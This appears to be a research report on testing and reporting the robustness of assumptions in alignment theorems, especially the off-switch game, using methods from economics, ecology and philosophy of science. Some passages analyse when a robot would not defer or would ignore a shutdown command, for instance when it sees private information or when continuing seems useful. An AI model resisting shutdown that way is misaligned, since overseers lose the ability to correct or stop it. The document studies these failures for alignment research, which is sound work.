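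Ecologists also have standard formats for reporting. They use the ODD protocol (for "overview, design concepts, details") to describe a simulation's purpose, entities, order of events and starting conditions. TRACE, a companion standard, covers how they built and tested the simulation, including the reasons for the simplifying assumptions, the checks on the code and the sensitivity analysis. Authors usually attach the TRACE document as a supplement, so a journal's page limit is no reason to leave out a test. Alignment researchers could publish their assumption lists and relaxation experiments in the same way.

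In 2009 and 2010, only 24% of simulation studies in *Ecological Modelling* and 12% in the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation* included any systematic sensitivity analysis. Fitting parameters to data was somewhat more common, at 37% and 14%. There seems to be no comparable count since then. These figures also give little information about structural tests. According to Adamson and Morozov, most work on model uncertainty concerns the parameters or which parts of the system interact, and modellers use the equations for individual processes without questioning them, so many of the studies in that 24% may never have changed the shape of a function.

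## Reporting every check, favourable or not: the practice in economics

Economists test their findings far more often than the simulation modellers in those two journals did. In *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026), Prallon surveyed the 56 papers that *American Economic Journal: Applied Economics* published in 2023. Fifty-two of them explicitly reported robustness checks, and the other four included something that arguably counts as one.

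In empirical economics, a robustness check means estimating the same effect again after changing some choice in the analysis. Economic theorists test robustness by changing an assumption of a model and deriving the conclusion again. An alignment theorem involves no data, so the theorists' practice is the closer comparison. But economists have studied the empirical practice much more thoroughly, and several of its problems can also occur in a theorem paper.

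### How often findings survive

An empirical economist might use a regression to estimate how a training programme affects wages, adjusting for other differences between people. She has to decide what to adjust for, whom to include and how to measure wages. These decisions make up the specification, and another economist could reasonably make them differently.

Brodeur et al. (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, organized independent teams to reanalyse 110 articles from 12 leading journals. They looked at 2,695 estimates that were originally statistically significant, meaning that a result so far from zero would be unlikely if there were no effect. After the teams changed the analysis, 72% were still significant in the same direction. The rate depended on what the teams changed:

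| What the team changed | Estimates | Still significant, same direction |
|---|---|---|
| The measure of the supposed cause | 160 | 78% |
| The control variables | 973 | 78% |
| The estimation method | 348 | 76% |
| The method of calculating uncertainty | 121 | 74% |
| The weights on observations | 66 | 74% |
| The sample | 966 | 64% |
| The measure of the outcome | 96 | 45% |

The rows overlap and cover different sets of papers, so they are not a clean comparison. Still, an author who varies only the control variables will probably get a more reassuring answer than one who also varies how she measures the outcome.

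Significance is also a crude measure of whether a result survives reanalysis. With a standard error of 1, an estimate of 2.0 is significant and an estimate of 1.9 is not, although they are almost the same. The median effect in the reanalyses was 99% of the published one, but 9% of the effects shrank to half their size or less, 16% at least doubled, and 6% changed direction.

Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues (2024), in *The Robustness Reproducibility of the American Economic Review*, found less robustness in 17 non-experimental papers from a top economics journal. On average, 46% of their tests of a paper's significant results were also significant, with a range of 17% to 88% across papers. The abstract of the 2025 version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The robustness reproducibility of the American Economic Review*, gives an average of 51% and a range from 0% to 93%.

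Both versions cover the same 17 papers. For the later one, two independent experts reviewed each set of tests, and the 51% counts only tests they rated at least as valid as the original analysis. The earlier abstract mentions no such filter. The excluded tests were probably less favourable than the rest, which would explain the higher average. Fewer tests per paper could explain the wider range. The filter addresses the objection that the tests were unreasonable, and about half of the remaining tests still failed.

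The gap between 51% and 72% is harder to explain. Averaging by paper doesn't account for it, because the average study in Brodeur et al. lost significance in 29% of its tests. The papers, the tests and the people running them all differed. Brodeur et al. found that more experienced teams reported less robustness, and suggest that such teams are better at spotting weak results. They also describe their sample as highly selective, because these journals require authors to share data and code. Their 72% may be too optimistic for economics as a whole.

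### Selective reporting

Almost every author reports checks, yet outsiders find many results that don't hold up. One likely reason is that authors run many specifications and report the ones that work. If an effect doesn't exist, an author who tries ten independent specifications has about a 40% chance of getting at least one result that is significant at the 5% level (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Specifications that use the same data are not independent, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

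Campbell and colleagues found a sign of this in the strength of the results. The 2024 version reports that the test statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) was on average 63% as large in their tests as in the original papers. The 2025 version puts the figure at 70%. If authors had picked their main specification at random from the reasonable ones, there would be no drop on average. Brodeur et al. found that published test statistics cluster just above the threshold for significance, and that those in the reanalyses don't. They call this strong evidence of publication bias, which can arise from the choices of journals as well as authors.

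Economists also seem to overrate their colleagues' results. Campbell and colleagues asked 359 economists to predict how well the papers would hold up. The predictions were too high, but they correlated with the actual outcomes.

Unlike a statistical estimate, a proof has no sampling error, so a result that holds under a relaxed assumption is still true even if the author reports it only because it held. But selective reporting misleads readers about the relaxations left out. Suppose an author tries eight relaxations, the conclusion fails in three, and the paper describes only the other five. Every statement in the paper is correct, but a reader who sees five successes out of five will expect the next relaxation to succeed too.

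### Checks that cannot detect the problem

Reporting every check doesn't help if none of them bears on the doubtful assumption. In *Robustness checks and robustness tests in applied economics*, Lu and White (2014) studied a common check in which the researcher adds or removes control variables and sees whether the main estimate changes. Economists often take a stable, plausible estimate as evidence that the regression has found a real causal effect, but Lu and White show that these checks, as commonly run, are neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of this.

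Passing robustness checks is not sufficient to show that an estimate is correct. Suppose a year of schooling raises pay by 5%. Abler people stay in school longer and would earn more anyway, and the data contain no measure of ability, so the regression gives 8%. The author then adds controls for region and month of birth. If these are unrelated to ability, the estimate stays at 8%, and every check passes even though each estimate is three percentage points too high.

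Now suppose the 5% estimate is correct and the author adds a control for occupation. Schooling raises pay partly by getting people into better-paid occupations, so a comparison within occupations might show only 2%, and the correct estimate would fail the check.

Both mistakes are possible with the off-switch game. An author could test deference under dozens of beliefs and several curves of human error and still miss the danger of Carey's robot with the reversed sign, if every test used a robot whose payoff is the human's payoff. In the other direction, deference fails if a coin flip replaces the human, but this is no objection to the theorem that a human who knows something is worth waiting for.

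An author can avoid both by writing down, before each test, what a pass and a failure would mean. *Robustness Tests*, in nickchk's econometrics guide, similarly warns against running a test just because it usually goes with a method, since people then run tests they don't need and miss ones they do.

### The robustness radius

Authors often sum up their checks by calling the results "qualitatively similar". Prallon proposes a number instead. Let θ₀ be the quantity that the main regression would find with unlimited data, which statisticians call its estimand, and let θ₁, θ₂ and so on be the estimands of the alternative regressions. Take the hypothesis that every alternative lies within a distance b of the main one:

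$$\max_j |\theta_0-\theta_j| \le b.$$

The robustness radius is the smallest b for which a statistical test does not reject this hypothesis. Lu and White had proposed testing b = 0, the case in which all the regressions have exactly the same estimand. Prallon considers that too strict for most checks because, for instance, merit pay will rarely have identical effects on wages under two reasonable definitions of it.

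Prallon's worked example is a study by Massenkoff and Wilmers of American workplaces between 1974 and 1991. They found that wages were lower where managers had discretion over pay than where pay followed standard rates. The estimated effect on log wages was −0.077 in one specification and −0.008 in another with stricter comparisons. Across all the checks on weights and definitions, the robustness radius was 0.012 for the first estimate, about 16% of its size, but 0.006 for the second, roughly three quarters of its size.

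Prallon calls a result robust with respect to sign if the radius is smaller than the main estimate. Both results qualify, although one of the second result's checks, which weights jobs by their number of employees, gives an estimate indistinguishable from zero (−0.002, with a standard error of 0.003). Massenkoff and Wilmers reported this exception themselves and traced it to jobs with more than 31 workers, which make up 5% of the observations but 54% of the employee-weighted sample. When Prallon used the version of that check without the largest jobs, the radius for the weighting checks fell by half. Readers can learn from Massenkoff and Wilmers's explanation which workplaces the finding may not fit, which they couldn't learn from the radius alone.

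Noise can also make the radius small. Prallon gives an example with estimates of 0 and 1.5, each with a standard error of 1. The radius is 0 if their errors are uncorrelated, because chance could easily produce the gap, but 1.27 if the correlation is 0.99. A radius of zero can therefore mean either that the specifications agree or that the data are too noisy to show that they disagree.

A theorem has no sampling noise, so the equivalent of the radius is the largest change in the conclusion across the author's tests. A breakdown point instead measures a change in an assumption. In the base case of the off-switch game, where waiting starts 1 ahead of acting, a 20% error rate reduced that lead by 0.68 and an asking cost of 0.6 reduced it by 0.6. An author who tried only those two changes separately would report a radius of 0.68 and conclude that waiting stays ahead. Trying them together raises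 the radius to 1.28, which is enough to put acting ahead. Unlike the radius, the breakdown points of 29% for errors and 1 for cost don't depend on which values the author tried, so they are more useful for assumptions that vary along a scale. The radius is better suited to changes that have no natural scale, such as swapping one error curve for another.

### How theorists vary their assumptions

Some economists fit a full theoretical model of people's decisions to data. Catherine, Ebrahimian and colleagues, in *Robustness Checks in Structural Analysis*, explain that robustness checks are much less common in simulation-based work of this kind, because re-estimating each alternative model takes so much computing time. They propose an approximation that takes little computing time.

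In pure theory, checking how much a result depends on an assumption means deriving the result again. Zebrowski (2024) describes gauging a model's sensitivity to its assumptions as a well-known procedure in theoretical economics. Solow's 1956 paper on growth is a good early example because, after dropping the assumption of fixed proportions, he went on to test his own model. The model's main conclusion is that the economy tends to settle into balanced growth with full employment. The paper includes sections called "Extensions" and "Qualifications" near the end.

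Under "Extensions", Solow changes one assumption at a time. He lets technology improve, lets people work more when wages rise, lets saving depend on the return to capital, adds an income tax, and lets population growth depend on income. Most of these changes leave the economy heading for balanced growth, but the last can trap a poor economy, which sinks back to where it was if it invests a little more but can start growing permanently if it invests a great deal more. Solow also notes when a reassuring result depends on a convenient formula. With his formula for labour supply, the long-run ratio of capital to labour doesn't change, though he says this would not hold in general.

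The "Qualifications" section describes cases where full employment fails. If the real wage is fixed, employment grows at a rate equal to the share of income saved times output per unit of capital. Suppose people save 12% of income and the labour force grows by 2% a year. If firms produce 0.25 units of output per unit of capital at the fixed wage, employment can grow by 3% a year, and labour becomes scarce. A higher fixed wage makes firms use more capital per worker. If this lowers output per unit of capital to 0.125, employment grows by only 1.5% a year, and unemployment keeps rising.

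Theorists can be quicker to test a rival's assumptions than their own. *The Artifact and the Experimental Report* treats Solow's opening remarks about crucial assumptions as groundwork for dismissing the prevailing approach. Solow used the same strategy against later growth models in *Perspectives on Growth Theory* (1994). These models explained permanent growth by assuming constant returns to capital, so that 20% more capital always yields 20% more output. Robert Lucas, who built one of them, had pointed out that slightly diminishing returns would end permanent growth, and Solow showed that the models also fail if returns are slightly increasing.

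Suppose output is K^(1+h), where K is the stock of capital, and people invest a fraction s of it. Then

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = sK^{1+h}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d}{dt}K^{-h} = -sh.$$

The quantity K^(−h) falls at a constant rate and reaches zero after a finite time, when capital becomes infinite. This takes the initial ratio of capital to output divided by sh. Solow uses a ratio of 1, s = 0.1 and h = 0.05. With that h, 20% more capital yields slightly more than 21% more output. Economists might not be able to detect such a small departure in real data, yet the model predicts infinite output within 200 years, or 600 years if the ratio is 3. To delay infinite output by a million years at a ratio of 1, h could be no larger than 0.00001. The assumption has a breakdown point of zero in both directions, and Solow reports what happens on each side.

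### A fragility result as the main finding

A theorist can also publish a failed check as a result in its own right. Economic models often assume common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, asked what happens when that chain is long but finite.

Two players usually do best if both choose A. Occasionally the situation changes and both would do better with B, but only the first player sees the change. Her computer then automatically emails the other player's computer, which automatically confirms, and the confirmations continue until a message gets lost. Suppose each message has a 1% chance of getting lost. Agreeing on the right choice earns each player 1, choosing B alone loses 2, and everything else earns 0. (These numbers are illustrative.) If the first player chooses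 A in the usual situation, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. If the second player has received nothing, the situation is probably the usual one, so he chooses A.
2. Suppose the first player's computer has sent one message and received no confirmation. Either the message got lost, which has a probability of 1%, or the confirmation did, which has a probability of 0.99%. The first is slightly more likely, and in that case he chooses A. If she chose B, she would lose 2 more than half the time and gain at most 1 otherwise, so she also chooses A.
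3. A second player who has received one message and no reply to his confirmation faces the same odds, and so does each player after any number of messages.

When the situation calls for B, about 99 messages get through on average before one is lost. The players still never choose B, although they could both do so and gain if they had true common knowledge. The same argument works for any chance of losing a message, however small.

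Economists then tested the fragility result itself. *Faulty Communication* reports that the result holds when messages are timed more realistically, and when more than two players meet publicly but never all at once. For players who can decide whether to communicate, it says only that the result "may be robust". Garber and colleagues' version of the off-switch game also assumes common knowledge, so it would be natural to relax that assumption by making the approval channel unreliable.

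### Removing a doubtful assumption

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that designs rules, such as those of an auction, for people with private information. In the 1980s Robert Wilson criticized theorists in this field for relying too much on common knowledge. A designer who assumes that everyone's beliefs are common knowledge can tailor the rules to those beliefs, and the rules may work badly if people's actual beliefs differ from the assumed ones.

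Changing an auction's payment rule can make the assumption unnecessary. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays her own bid, a bidder who values the item at 70 should bid less than 70, and how much less depends on what she expects others to bid. If the winner instead pays the second-highest bid, she should bid 70 whatever she expects, so the designer no longer needs to know anything about her beliefs. Bidding 80 would change the outcome only if the highest rival bid were between 70 and 80, and then she would pay more than the item is worth to her. Bidding 60 could only make her lose the item when she could have bought it for less than 70.

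In *Robust mechanism design*, Bergemann and Morris compare two standards for a set of rules. The first is that following the rules is best for each participant on average, given her beliefs. The second is stricter: following the rules must remain best even for someone who knows the others' private information, provided that the others follow them too. They ask when meeting the first standard under all possible beliefs requires meeting the second. They prove that it does in a class of "separable" problems, which includes those where the planner wants one specific outcome in each situation and those with unrestricted payments. It does not in general, and they give counterexamples in which payments have to balance. The abstract states both where the equivalence holds and where it fails.

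In the off-switch game, the breakdown point for human error is zero over all possible robot beliefs, so designers who want to allow for error have to limit the robot's beliefs or change its objective.

### Rules for a theorem paper

The evidence on selective reporting suggests listing the relaxations and their ranges before deriving any results, and publishing the dated list with the paper. To study what predicts robustness, Brodeur et al. similarly specified 12 hypotheses in advance and had six independent teams test them. Prallon also says researchers should choose their checks before computing the radius.

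A theorist can't list every relaxation in advance, because finding the right weaker assumption is often part of the research. Garber and colleagues' redundancy condition, for example, would be hard to think of before seeing why deference fails. Authors should be free to add relaxations later as long as they mark them as additions.

They should also report every item on the list, including failures and attempts they gave up on. An abandoned proof is ambiguous, since the claim may be false or merely hard to prove, but it shows other researchers where to look. For each failure, the paper should give the size of the change and how much it costs. A report on the base case of the off-switch game might look like this:

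| Relaxation | When listed | Outcome | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human errs at a constant rate e | In advance | Holds up to a limit | e up to 29% |
| Asking costs c | In advance | Holds up to a limit | c up to 1, the harm a perfect veto prevents |
| Both together | Added later | Holds up to a limit | 3.4e + c up to 1 |
| Human and robot see different things | In advance | Fails | In the File Deletion Game, always asking earns 1 out of a possible 1.75 |
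| Physical situation changes between rounds | In advance | Abandoned | No formula found, no simulation run |
| Robot reads her messages before deciding | In advance | Not tried | Unknown |

Finally, someone other than the author should choose some of the tests. Journal referees already do this in economics, although according to Brodeur et al. they rarely see the data and code. An author could send a critic the list of assumptions and ask which two to relax, and over what ranges, before working on either.

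An outsider who hopes to overturn a result can search for a specification that breaks it, just as an author can search for one that saves it. The Institute for Replication, which ran the project on 110 articles, tells its teams that their aim is not to show that results fail. Only 3.6% of the teams said they chose a paper because of prior beliefs about whether it would replicate. A biased critic of a theorem can do less harm, because anyone can check a counterexample, but could still relax an assumption in an irrelevant way, such as by replacing the human with a coin. The critic should therefore explain why the relaxation matters for real systems.

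Many of the institute's teams worked at one-day events called replication games. Groups of researchers from the same subfield choose a paper from a shortlist about three weeks before the event, then reanalyse it together on the day. By late 2025 the institute had held 80 of these events with more than 3,500 researchers. Theorists could do the same with short alignment papers, since a small group can rederive a result like the off-switch theorem in a day and try several relaxations of its assumptions.

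The institute sends each report to the original authors before releasing it, and publishes any response alongside it. About 95% of the authors it contacted replied. Around two thirds of the teams said talking to the authors had improved their reports, often because the authors clarified a variable or a procedure. Some disagreement remained for 23% of the articles.

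## How much a result gains from surviving changed assumptions

Economists test their results so often partly because they expect a result that survives to be more trustworthy. For a theorem, survival proves that the conclusion doesn't need the assumption the author changed. Philosophers of science have disagreed for more than thirty years about whether survival also makes the conclusion more likely to hold in the real world.

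### False models that agree

Levins's remark about independent lies suggests that scientists can learn about the world by comparing models that are all inaccurate. Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected by asking what the modellers know about their models. There are three possibilities:

1. They know that one of the models is true, but not which one. Any result that all the models share must then be true.
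2. They know that every model is false. A shared result could then be false as well.
3. They don't know whether any of the models is true. The shared result might come from a true model, or from a mistake that all the models have in common.

Only the first case guarantees the result, and it is rare. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, people on a checkerboard move until enough of their neighbours belong to their own group. Suppose the groups separate no matter how far people can see. Houkes and colleagues explain that this would establish something about a real city only if the set of models included a correct model of that city.

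Orzack and Sober's example of the second case comes from evolutionary biology. Every model in which natural selection is the only force acting on a population implies that the population is infinite, but no real population is.

They also denied that data could turn agreement between models into evidence. Suppose two models fit the data and share a result. If different data would have led scientists to reject both models but keep believing the shared result, then the data never tested that result.

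Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, described the more modest aim of finding out how many details modellers can ignore and still understand a system. Weisberg (2006), in *Robustness Analysis*, kept the idea of confirmation but changed what the test supports. In his account, modellers should identify the structure that the agreeing models share, then state that, other things being equal, the result follows if a real system has this structure. Support for this conditional claim comes partly from earlier evidence that this kind of mathematics can represent this kind of system.

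For the off-switch game, the conditional might be that if a robot wants what is good for the human and can learn what that is from her choice, it will let her decide. Deriving deference under many different beliefs supports this conditional but gives no evidence that any actual AI system wants what is good for the human.

Houkes and Vaesen make this point against Weisberg in *Robust!*, writing that "robustness analysis cannot confirm its own constraints." They imagine a family of models in which weights joined by springs slide on a frictionless surface. Even if every model in the family showed some behaviour that physicists had observed, this would be no reason to believe that real surfaces lack friction.

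### Separating the assumptions that matter

Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, object that Orzack and Sober treat a model as simply true or false. A model is a bundle of assumptions, and some can be true while others are false. They distinguish three kinds:

- *Substantial assumptions* describe the mechanism that the modeller wants to study. In the off-switch game, one is that the human knows something the robot doesn't.
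- *Galilean assumptions* leave out a factor that probably matters, so that the mechanism is easier to see. Free feedback is an example.
- *Tractability assumptions* are there only to make the mathematics work. The normal belief in the theorem about an error-prone human is one.

The modeller usually has some confidence in the substantial assumptions and none in the tractability assumptions. If the result survives when she replaces one false tractability assumption with another, she can be more confident that the mechanism produces it. Kuorikoski and colleagues say only that this makes the inference from the mechanism to the result more reliable, and they don't call it empirical confirmation.

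This also answers the example of infinite populations. Natural selection couldn't make a population infinite, so infinite size is a simplification, not a result anyone would want to test. As for the data, if two models fit them equally well, the data can support only what the models have in common, and modellers have to compare the models to find out what that is.

Their main case is Paul Krugman's model, in which manufacturers cluster in one region when large-scale production is much cheaper, firms have market power and transport costs are low. To avoid modelling a transport industry, Krugman assumed that a fraction of each shipment melts like an iceberg. If a fifth melts, a firm has to send 125 units for 100 to arrive. Other economists replaced the iceberg with costs that rise in proportion to distance, and also changed the formula for what consumers want. The main conclusion still held.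 Krugman's model also implies that a small change in conditions can suddenly tip industry into one region, but this transition becomes gradual if the growing region gets congested or if firms differ from one another.

Lisciandra (2017), in *Robustness analysis and tractability in modeling*, argues that philosophers often confuse this kind of test with making a model more realistic. When a modeller replaces one unrealistic assumption with another, neither version deserves more trust than the other, so any support for the result has to come from their agreement. If the new assumption is more realistic, the new version becomes the standard for judging the old one.

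Suppose a company measures its operators and finds that they press the wrong button 10% of the time. In the base case of the off-switch game, waiting is then worth 2.06 and acting 1.4, so the robot still waits. The measurement is the reason to believe this result, and adding that a model with perfect operators gives the same answer would not strengthen it. If the two models gave different answers, the author should discard the one with perfect operators. By contrast, deriving deference for a two-valued belief and again for a uniform one compares two assumptions that were both chosen for convenience. Calling both cases "robustness checks" hides that they support the result in different ways.

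Lisciandra also points out that modellers often can't change a tractability assumption by itself, because the rest of the mathematics depends on it. The economists who dropped the assumption of iceberg transport costs also had to change their assumptions about consumers. The conclusion still held, so neither original assumption was indispensable. If it had failed, nobody could have told which change was responsible. An alignment theorist who adds a second robot to the off-switch game has the same problem, because she must also decide what the robots know about each other and whether one switch stops both.

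### Are the variants independent?

Agreement among variants of a model may add little evidence, just as ten newspapers that reprint one mistaken report provide no more evidence than the first. *Buyer beware* (Odenbaugh and Alexandrova, 2011) argues that the same modellers, using the same standard tools, choose the variants and may choose ones that preserve a favourite result. Some false assumptions also remain in every variant. The paper concludes that comparing models helps scientists discover hypotheses but doesn't confirm them.

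One of their examples is the revenue equivalence theorem, according to which different kinds of auction bring the seller the same average revenue under certain conditions. The theorem still holds under many changes to its assumptions, but it fails when one bidder's valuation carries information about another's, as when they bid for the same oil field.

Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, replied that this example fits their account. Economists know that the theorem depends on an assumption that is often false, so they have no reason to trust it where that assumption fails, even if it survives changes to other assumptions. They also rejected the demand to remove every false assumption before drawing any conclusion. No model could meet that demand, and a model with a slightly wrong value for the gravitational constant still represents gravity.

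They conceded more about independence, agreeing that a few variants from one modeller's toolbox can't provide independent evidence. They required that nobody have a prior reason to think that two false assumptions distort the result in the same way. This condition is more likely to hold when many researchers work on a model, especially since rivals have an incentive to show that a result is fragile. They said they didn't know whether modellers favour robust results overall, but would bet against it.

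If modellers adjust a simulation until it agrees with an earlier result, its agreement is not independent evidence for that result. This may have happened in at least one well-known case, the Volterra principle, which gets much of its reputation from holding in simulations of individual animals as well as in equations. Houkes and colleagues describe how researchers may discard a simulation that fails to reproduce the principle and build a more sophisticated one that succeeds. Lisciandra adds that Weisberg and Reisman had to introduce a limit on prey numbers to get comparable results.

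Several philosophers have tried to express the argument in terms of probability. Two pieces of evidence support a hypothesis more strongly together than separately if each supports it and they are independent in the right way. In 2012, Justus tried applying this rule to climate models, with the models as the evidence and their shared core as the hypothesis, and found that it made no sense. Each model assumes the core, so it can't be evidence for the core. The models also contradict one another, so the probability that two of them are both true is zero, and the rule requires dividing by that probability.

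Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, suggests treating the models' results as the evidence, which avoids both problems, but she argues that the results are still not independent. She contrasts them with readings from bathroom scales. If several scales from different manufacturers all show 300 pounds, the person almost certainly weighs 300 pounds, because the person's weight causes the readings and the scales are unlikely to share a fault. No such causal process connects a real system's behaviour to what a theorist derives on paper.

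Harris then considers what independence would require. Suppose a scientist already knows that a poison favours prey over predators. If two models were independent, learning that one implies this effect would not change how strongly she expects the other to imply it. But it does change her expectation, because the models share a mechanism. Harris also considers a weaker version, in which the scientist already knows that this mechanism produces the effect in nature. Independence still fails if the models share other simplifications. It can also fail in the opposite direction. If at most one of two feeding curves can be adequate, success with one is a reason to expect failure with the other.

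Suppose an author initially gives a 50% chance that a conclusion holds for real systems. If it holds, every variant of her model will imply it, and if it doesn't, each variant still has a 30% chance of implying it because of some false assumption. These probabilities are invented for illustration. After one variant implies the conclusion, the probability that it holds rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3), or 77%.

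What happens after more successes depends on where the 30% comes from. If each variant has its own independent chance of error, the probability that five are all misleading is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If an assumption that all five share causes most of the errors, they will usually be misleading together. In the table, each variant taken alone has the same 30% chance of error, and only the shared part differs:

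| Chance that the shared assumption misleads every variant | After one success | After two | After five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77% | 92% | 99.8% |
| 15% | 77% | 85% | 87% |
| 28% | 77% | 78% | 78% |

In the last row, four extra variants add about one percentage point. A thousand more would add almost nothing, because the probability cannot exceed 1/(1 + s), where s is the shared chance of error.

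The calculation also assumes that the variants are more likely to imply the conclusion if it is true, which Harris would question. If they were just as likely to imply a false conclusion, even a thousand successes would leave the probability at 50%.

Authors will rarely be able to estimate these probabilities. It is more practical to ask which rival explanation of the result each test could rule out, an approach Houkes and colleagues credit to Schupbach. For example, someone might suspect that the robot defers only because the theorist gave it a normally distributed belief. Deriving deference with a uniform belief rules that out, and trying three more distributions adds little unless someone has a reason to suspect that they would change the result. This approach seems the best fit for theorems.

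### The core that alignment theorems share

By this standard, the published work on the off-switch game has eliminated several explanations of deference but barely tested one other. Theorists have let the human make errors, hold private information and have several goals, and have added costs and extra rounds. Nearly all of these variants still have a single robot that chooses whatever has the highest expected payoff. In the assumption list above, only Neth changes how the robot chooses.

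Suppose a company trains a robot that has learned to act whenever an action will probably help, without weighing the payoffs. In the base case the action helps with probability 0.8, so the robot acts, and the human gets 1.4 instead of 2.4. As with Carey's reversed sign, varying the beliefs and error curves would never reveal this failure, because every model would still contain a robot that maximizes.

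Part of the core is easy to relax by letting the robot settle for any option whose expected payoff is within m of the best. In the base case, waiting is ahead by 1, so deference is guaranteed only if m is below 1. For the confident hotel-booking robot, waiting is ahead by 0.5, so m has to be below 0.5. (This calculation is also original.) These limits cover robots that nearly maximize expected payoff, but not a robot with an unrelated habit, whose choices may fall short of the best by any amount.

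Kuorikoski and colleagues concede that if a whole field relies on core assumptions that nobody questions, no amount of robustness analysis will help it find real mechanisms. They don't think economics or biology is in that position. Work on the off-switch game looks closer to it, at least in assuming that the robot maximizes a payoff. More variants that keep this assumption won't help much. Theorists could derive results for other kinds of decision-maker, and experimenters could check whether the choices of trained AI systems fit any stable payoff.

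### What a failed test can teach

A single variant in which the conclusion fails proves that the shared core of a theorist's models isn't enough to produce that conclusion, provided the variant contains the core. Successful variants leave open whether the core is enough. The File Deletion Game was such a failing variant for the off-switch theorem, and Garber and colleagues then found the redundancy condition.

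Failures under changed assumptions also tend to be more informative than survivals because authors expect them less. One bit is the information gained from a fair coin toss. If an author is 90% sure that her theorem will survive a change, its survival gives her 0.15 bits and its failure gives her 3.3. The test gives her 0.47 bits on average, compared with one bit for a test she thinks equally likely to go either way. If she has time for only a few tests, she can expect to learn more by choosing ones her theorem could plausibly fail.

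Houkes and colleagues give an example from the study of scientific communities. In a simulation by Zollman, scientists could do better when they shared results with fewer colleagues, and several other simulations produced the same finding. Borg and colleagues then built a simulation in which scientists exchange arguments, and it did not reproduce the finding. They identified the assumptions responsible, which helped to show what kinds of research the earlier finding applies to, as another successful simulation would not have done.

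An author still has to interpret the failure. According to Kuorikoski and colleagues, the original result may have been an artefact of convenient mathematics, or the failure may have revealed a factor that matters in the real system. When deference fails because asking takes too much of people's time, the second reading is clearly right, since real questions do take time. When a predator–prey model's critical carrying capacity depends heavily on the choice of feeding curve, the number probably reflects the formula more than the animals. An author can usually decide between the two readings by checking whether the changed assumption corresponds to anything observable.

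Houkes and colleagues say only that negative results are sometimes at least as valuable as positive ones. We learn little from a failure if the new assumption is less plausible than the old one, or if the author changed several things at once.

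## Writing the fragility statement, and judging those in published papers

Most readers will see only a sentence or two about the test results. Good tests are wasted if the paper merely warns that deference "may not hold" when people make mistakes, even though the author knows it holds up to an error rate of 29%. It helps to give every row of the assumption list one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | What the author has to supply | Example from the off-switch game |
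|---|---|---|
| The result survives | A proof that doesn't use the assumption | The robot's belief need not match the true distribution of u |
| It survives up to a stated bound | The breakdown point, and the values of everything held fixed | A constant error rate of up to 29% in the base case |
| It fails | A counterexample | The File Deletion Game, where the robot sees something the human can't |
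| Untested | A note on anything the author tried | A robot that reads the human's messages before deciding |

Authors sometimes write that a result fails without an assumption when they mean only that their proof uses it. Unless they have a counterexample, the right verdict is "untested". The verdict is also "untested" if a computer search finds no case where the result fails.

Each verdict applies to one assumption and one conclusion. Deference survives a human who approves everything, for example, but her protection doesn't.

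### Where each verdict goes

People mostly repeat what they read in the abstract, so the abstract should name the failure most likely to occur where the result has to work. Any bounds belong in a remark directly after the theorem, written in the theorem's symbols and with at least one worked numerical example. The remaining failures and everything untested go in the limitations section, and the full table can go in an appendix.

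For the off-switch game, the abstract might read:

> A robot that is unsure what a rational human wants will let her switch it off. It may not let her if it sees something she cannot. If asking has any downside, a sufficiently confident robot will not ask.

The remark after the theorem:

> The theorem holds for any belief with a finite average, even a mistaken one. Let G be the expected gain from good actions and L the expected loss from bad ones, with G at least as large as L. If the human errs at a constant rate e and asking reduces the payoff by c, the robot still waits when c ≤ L − e(G + L). For an action worth +3 with probability 0.8 and −5 otherwise, the robot still waits with an error rate of up to about 29% if c is 0, or with c up to 1 if the human makes no errors, but not with both at their limits.

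And the limitations section:

> When the human and the robot see different things, always asking may not be optimal. In the File Deletion Game, always asking earns 1 out of a possible 1.75. If the robot's observation adds nothing to the human's, some optimal policy always asks. In a repeated game, the robot may ignore a shutdown command because it could still be useful later. We have not tested a robot that reads the human's messages before deciding, or one whose choices are not consistent with any stable payoff.

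An author may report the successes in the abstract and the failures only in the limitations section. Someone who reads only the abstract would then apply the theorem to robots with private information, which most useful robots have.

### What the checklists ask for

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, already asks authors for something close to a fragility statement. Every submission must include a checklist, and the 2026 version has two relevant questions. One is whether the paper discusses its limitations. In the guidelines for that question, NeurIPS tells authors to point out strong assumptions, such as independence or noiseless settings, and "how robust the results are to violations of these assumptions". It also asks them to consider how the assumptions might fail in practice and what would follow.

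The next question is whether each theoretical result comes with "the full set of assumptions and a complete (and correct) proof". An author can answer this by going through her own proof, but to say how robust the result is, she usually has to prove something new. For example, in their theorem about a human who makes mistakes, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state that the robot's belief is a normal distribution, which is enough to answer the question about assumptions. To follow the robustness guideline, they would also have to report what happens to their formula under other beliefs.

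Authors can easily satisfy the checklist without addressing robustness. The question is only whether the paper discusses limitations, and robustness appears only in the guidelines below it, so an author can truthfully answer yes after writing a paragraph about future work.

The *Responsible NLP Research checklist*, which authors fill in when they submit language technology papers to ACL Rolling Review, is largely based on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist, so it has almost the same sentence about robustness. It has no separate question about the assumptions behind a proof. Authors can answer "no" on either checklist if they justify it, and both checklists state that reviewers will not penalize honesty about limitations, so authors can admit that they have tested nothing.

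In its 2026 guidance on theory papers, however, NeurIPS tells reviewers to weigh the assumptions against the novelty of the result and the norms of the literature, but not to ask whether the result still holds without those assumptions. A reviewer could accept a doubtful assumption because earlier papers made it too, which is one of the excuses on Pfleiderer's list. This may partly explain why the checklist has had little effect on theory papers.

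### Lower bounds on alignment

The four verdicts are also useful for judging papers that don't use them. The three papers discussed here illustrate how, but they are too few to show how common any fault is. The calculations that go beyond those papers are original to this report.

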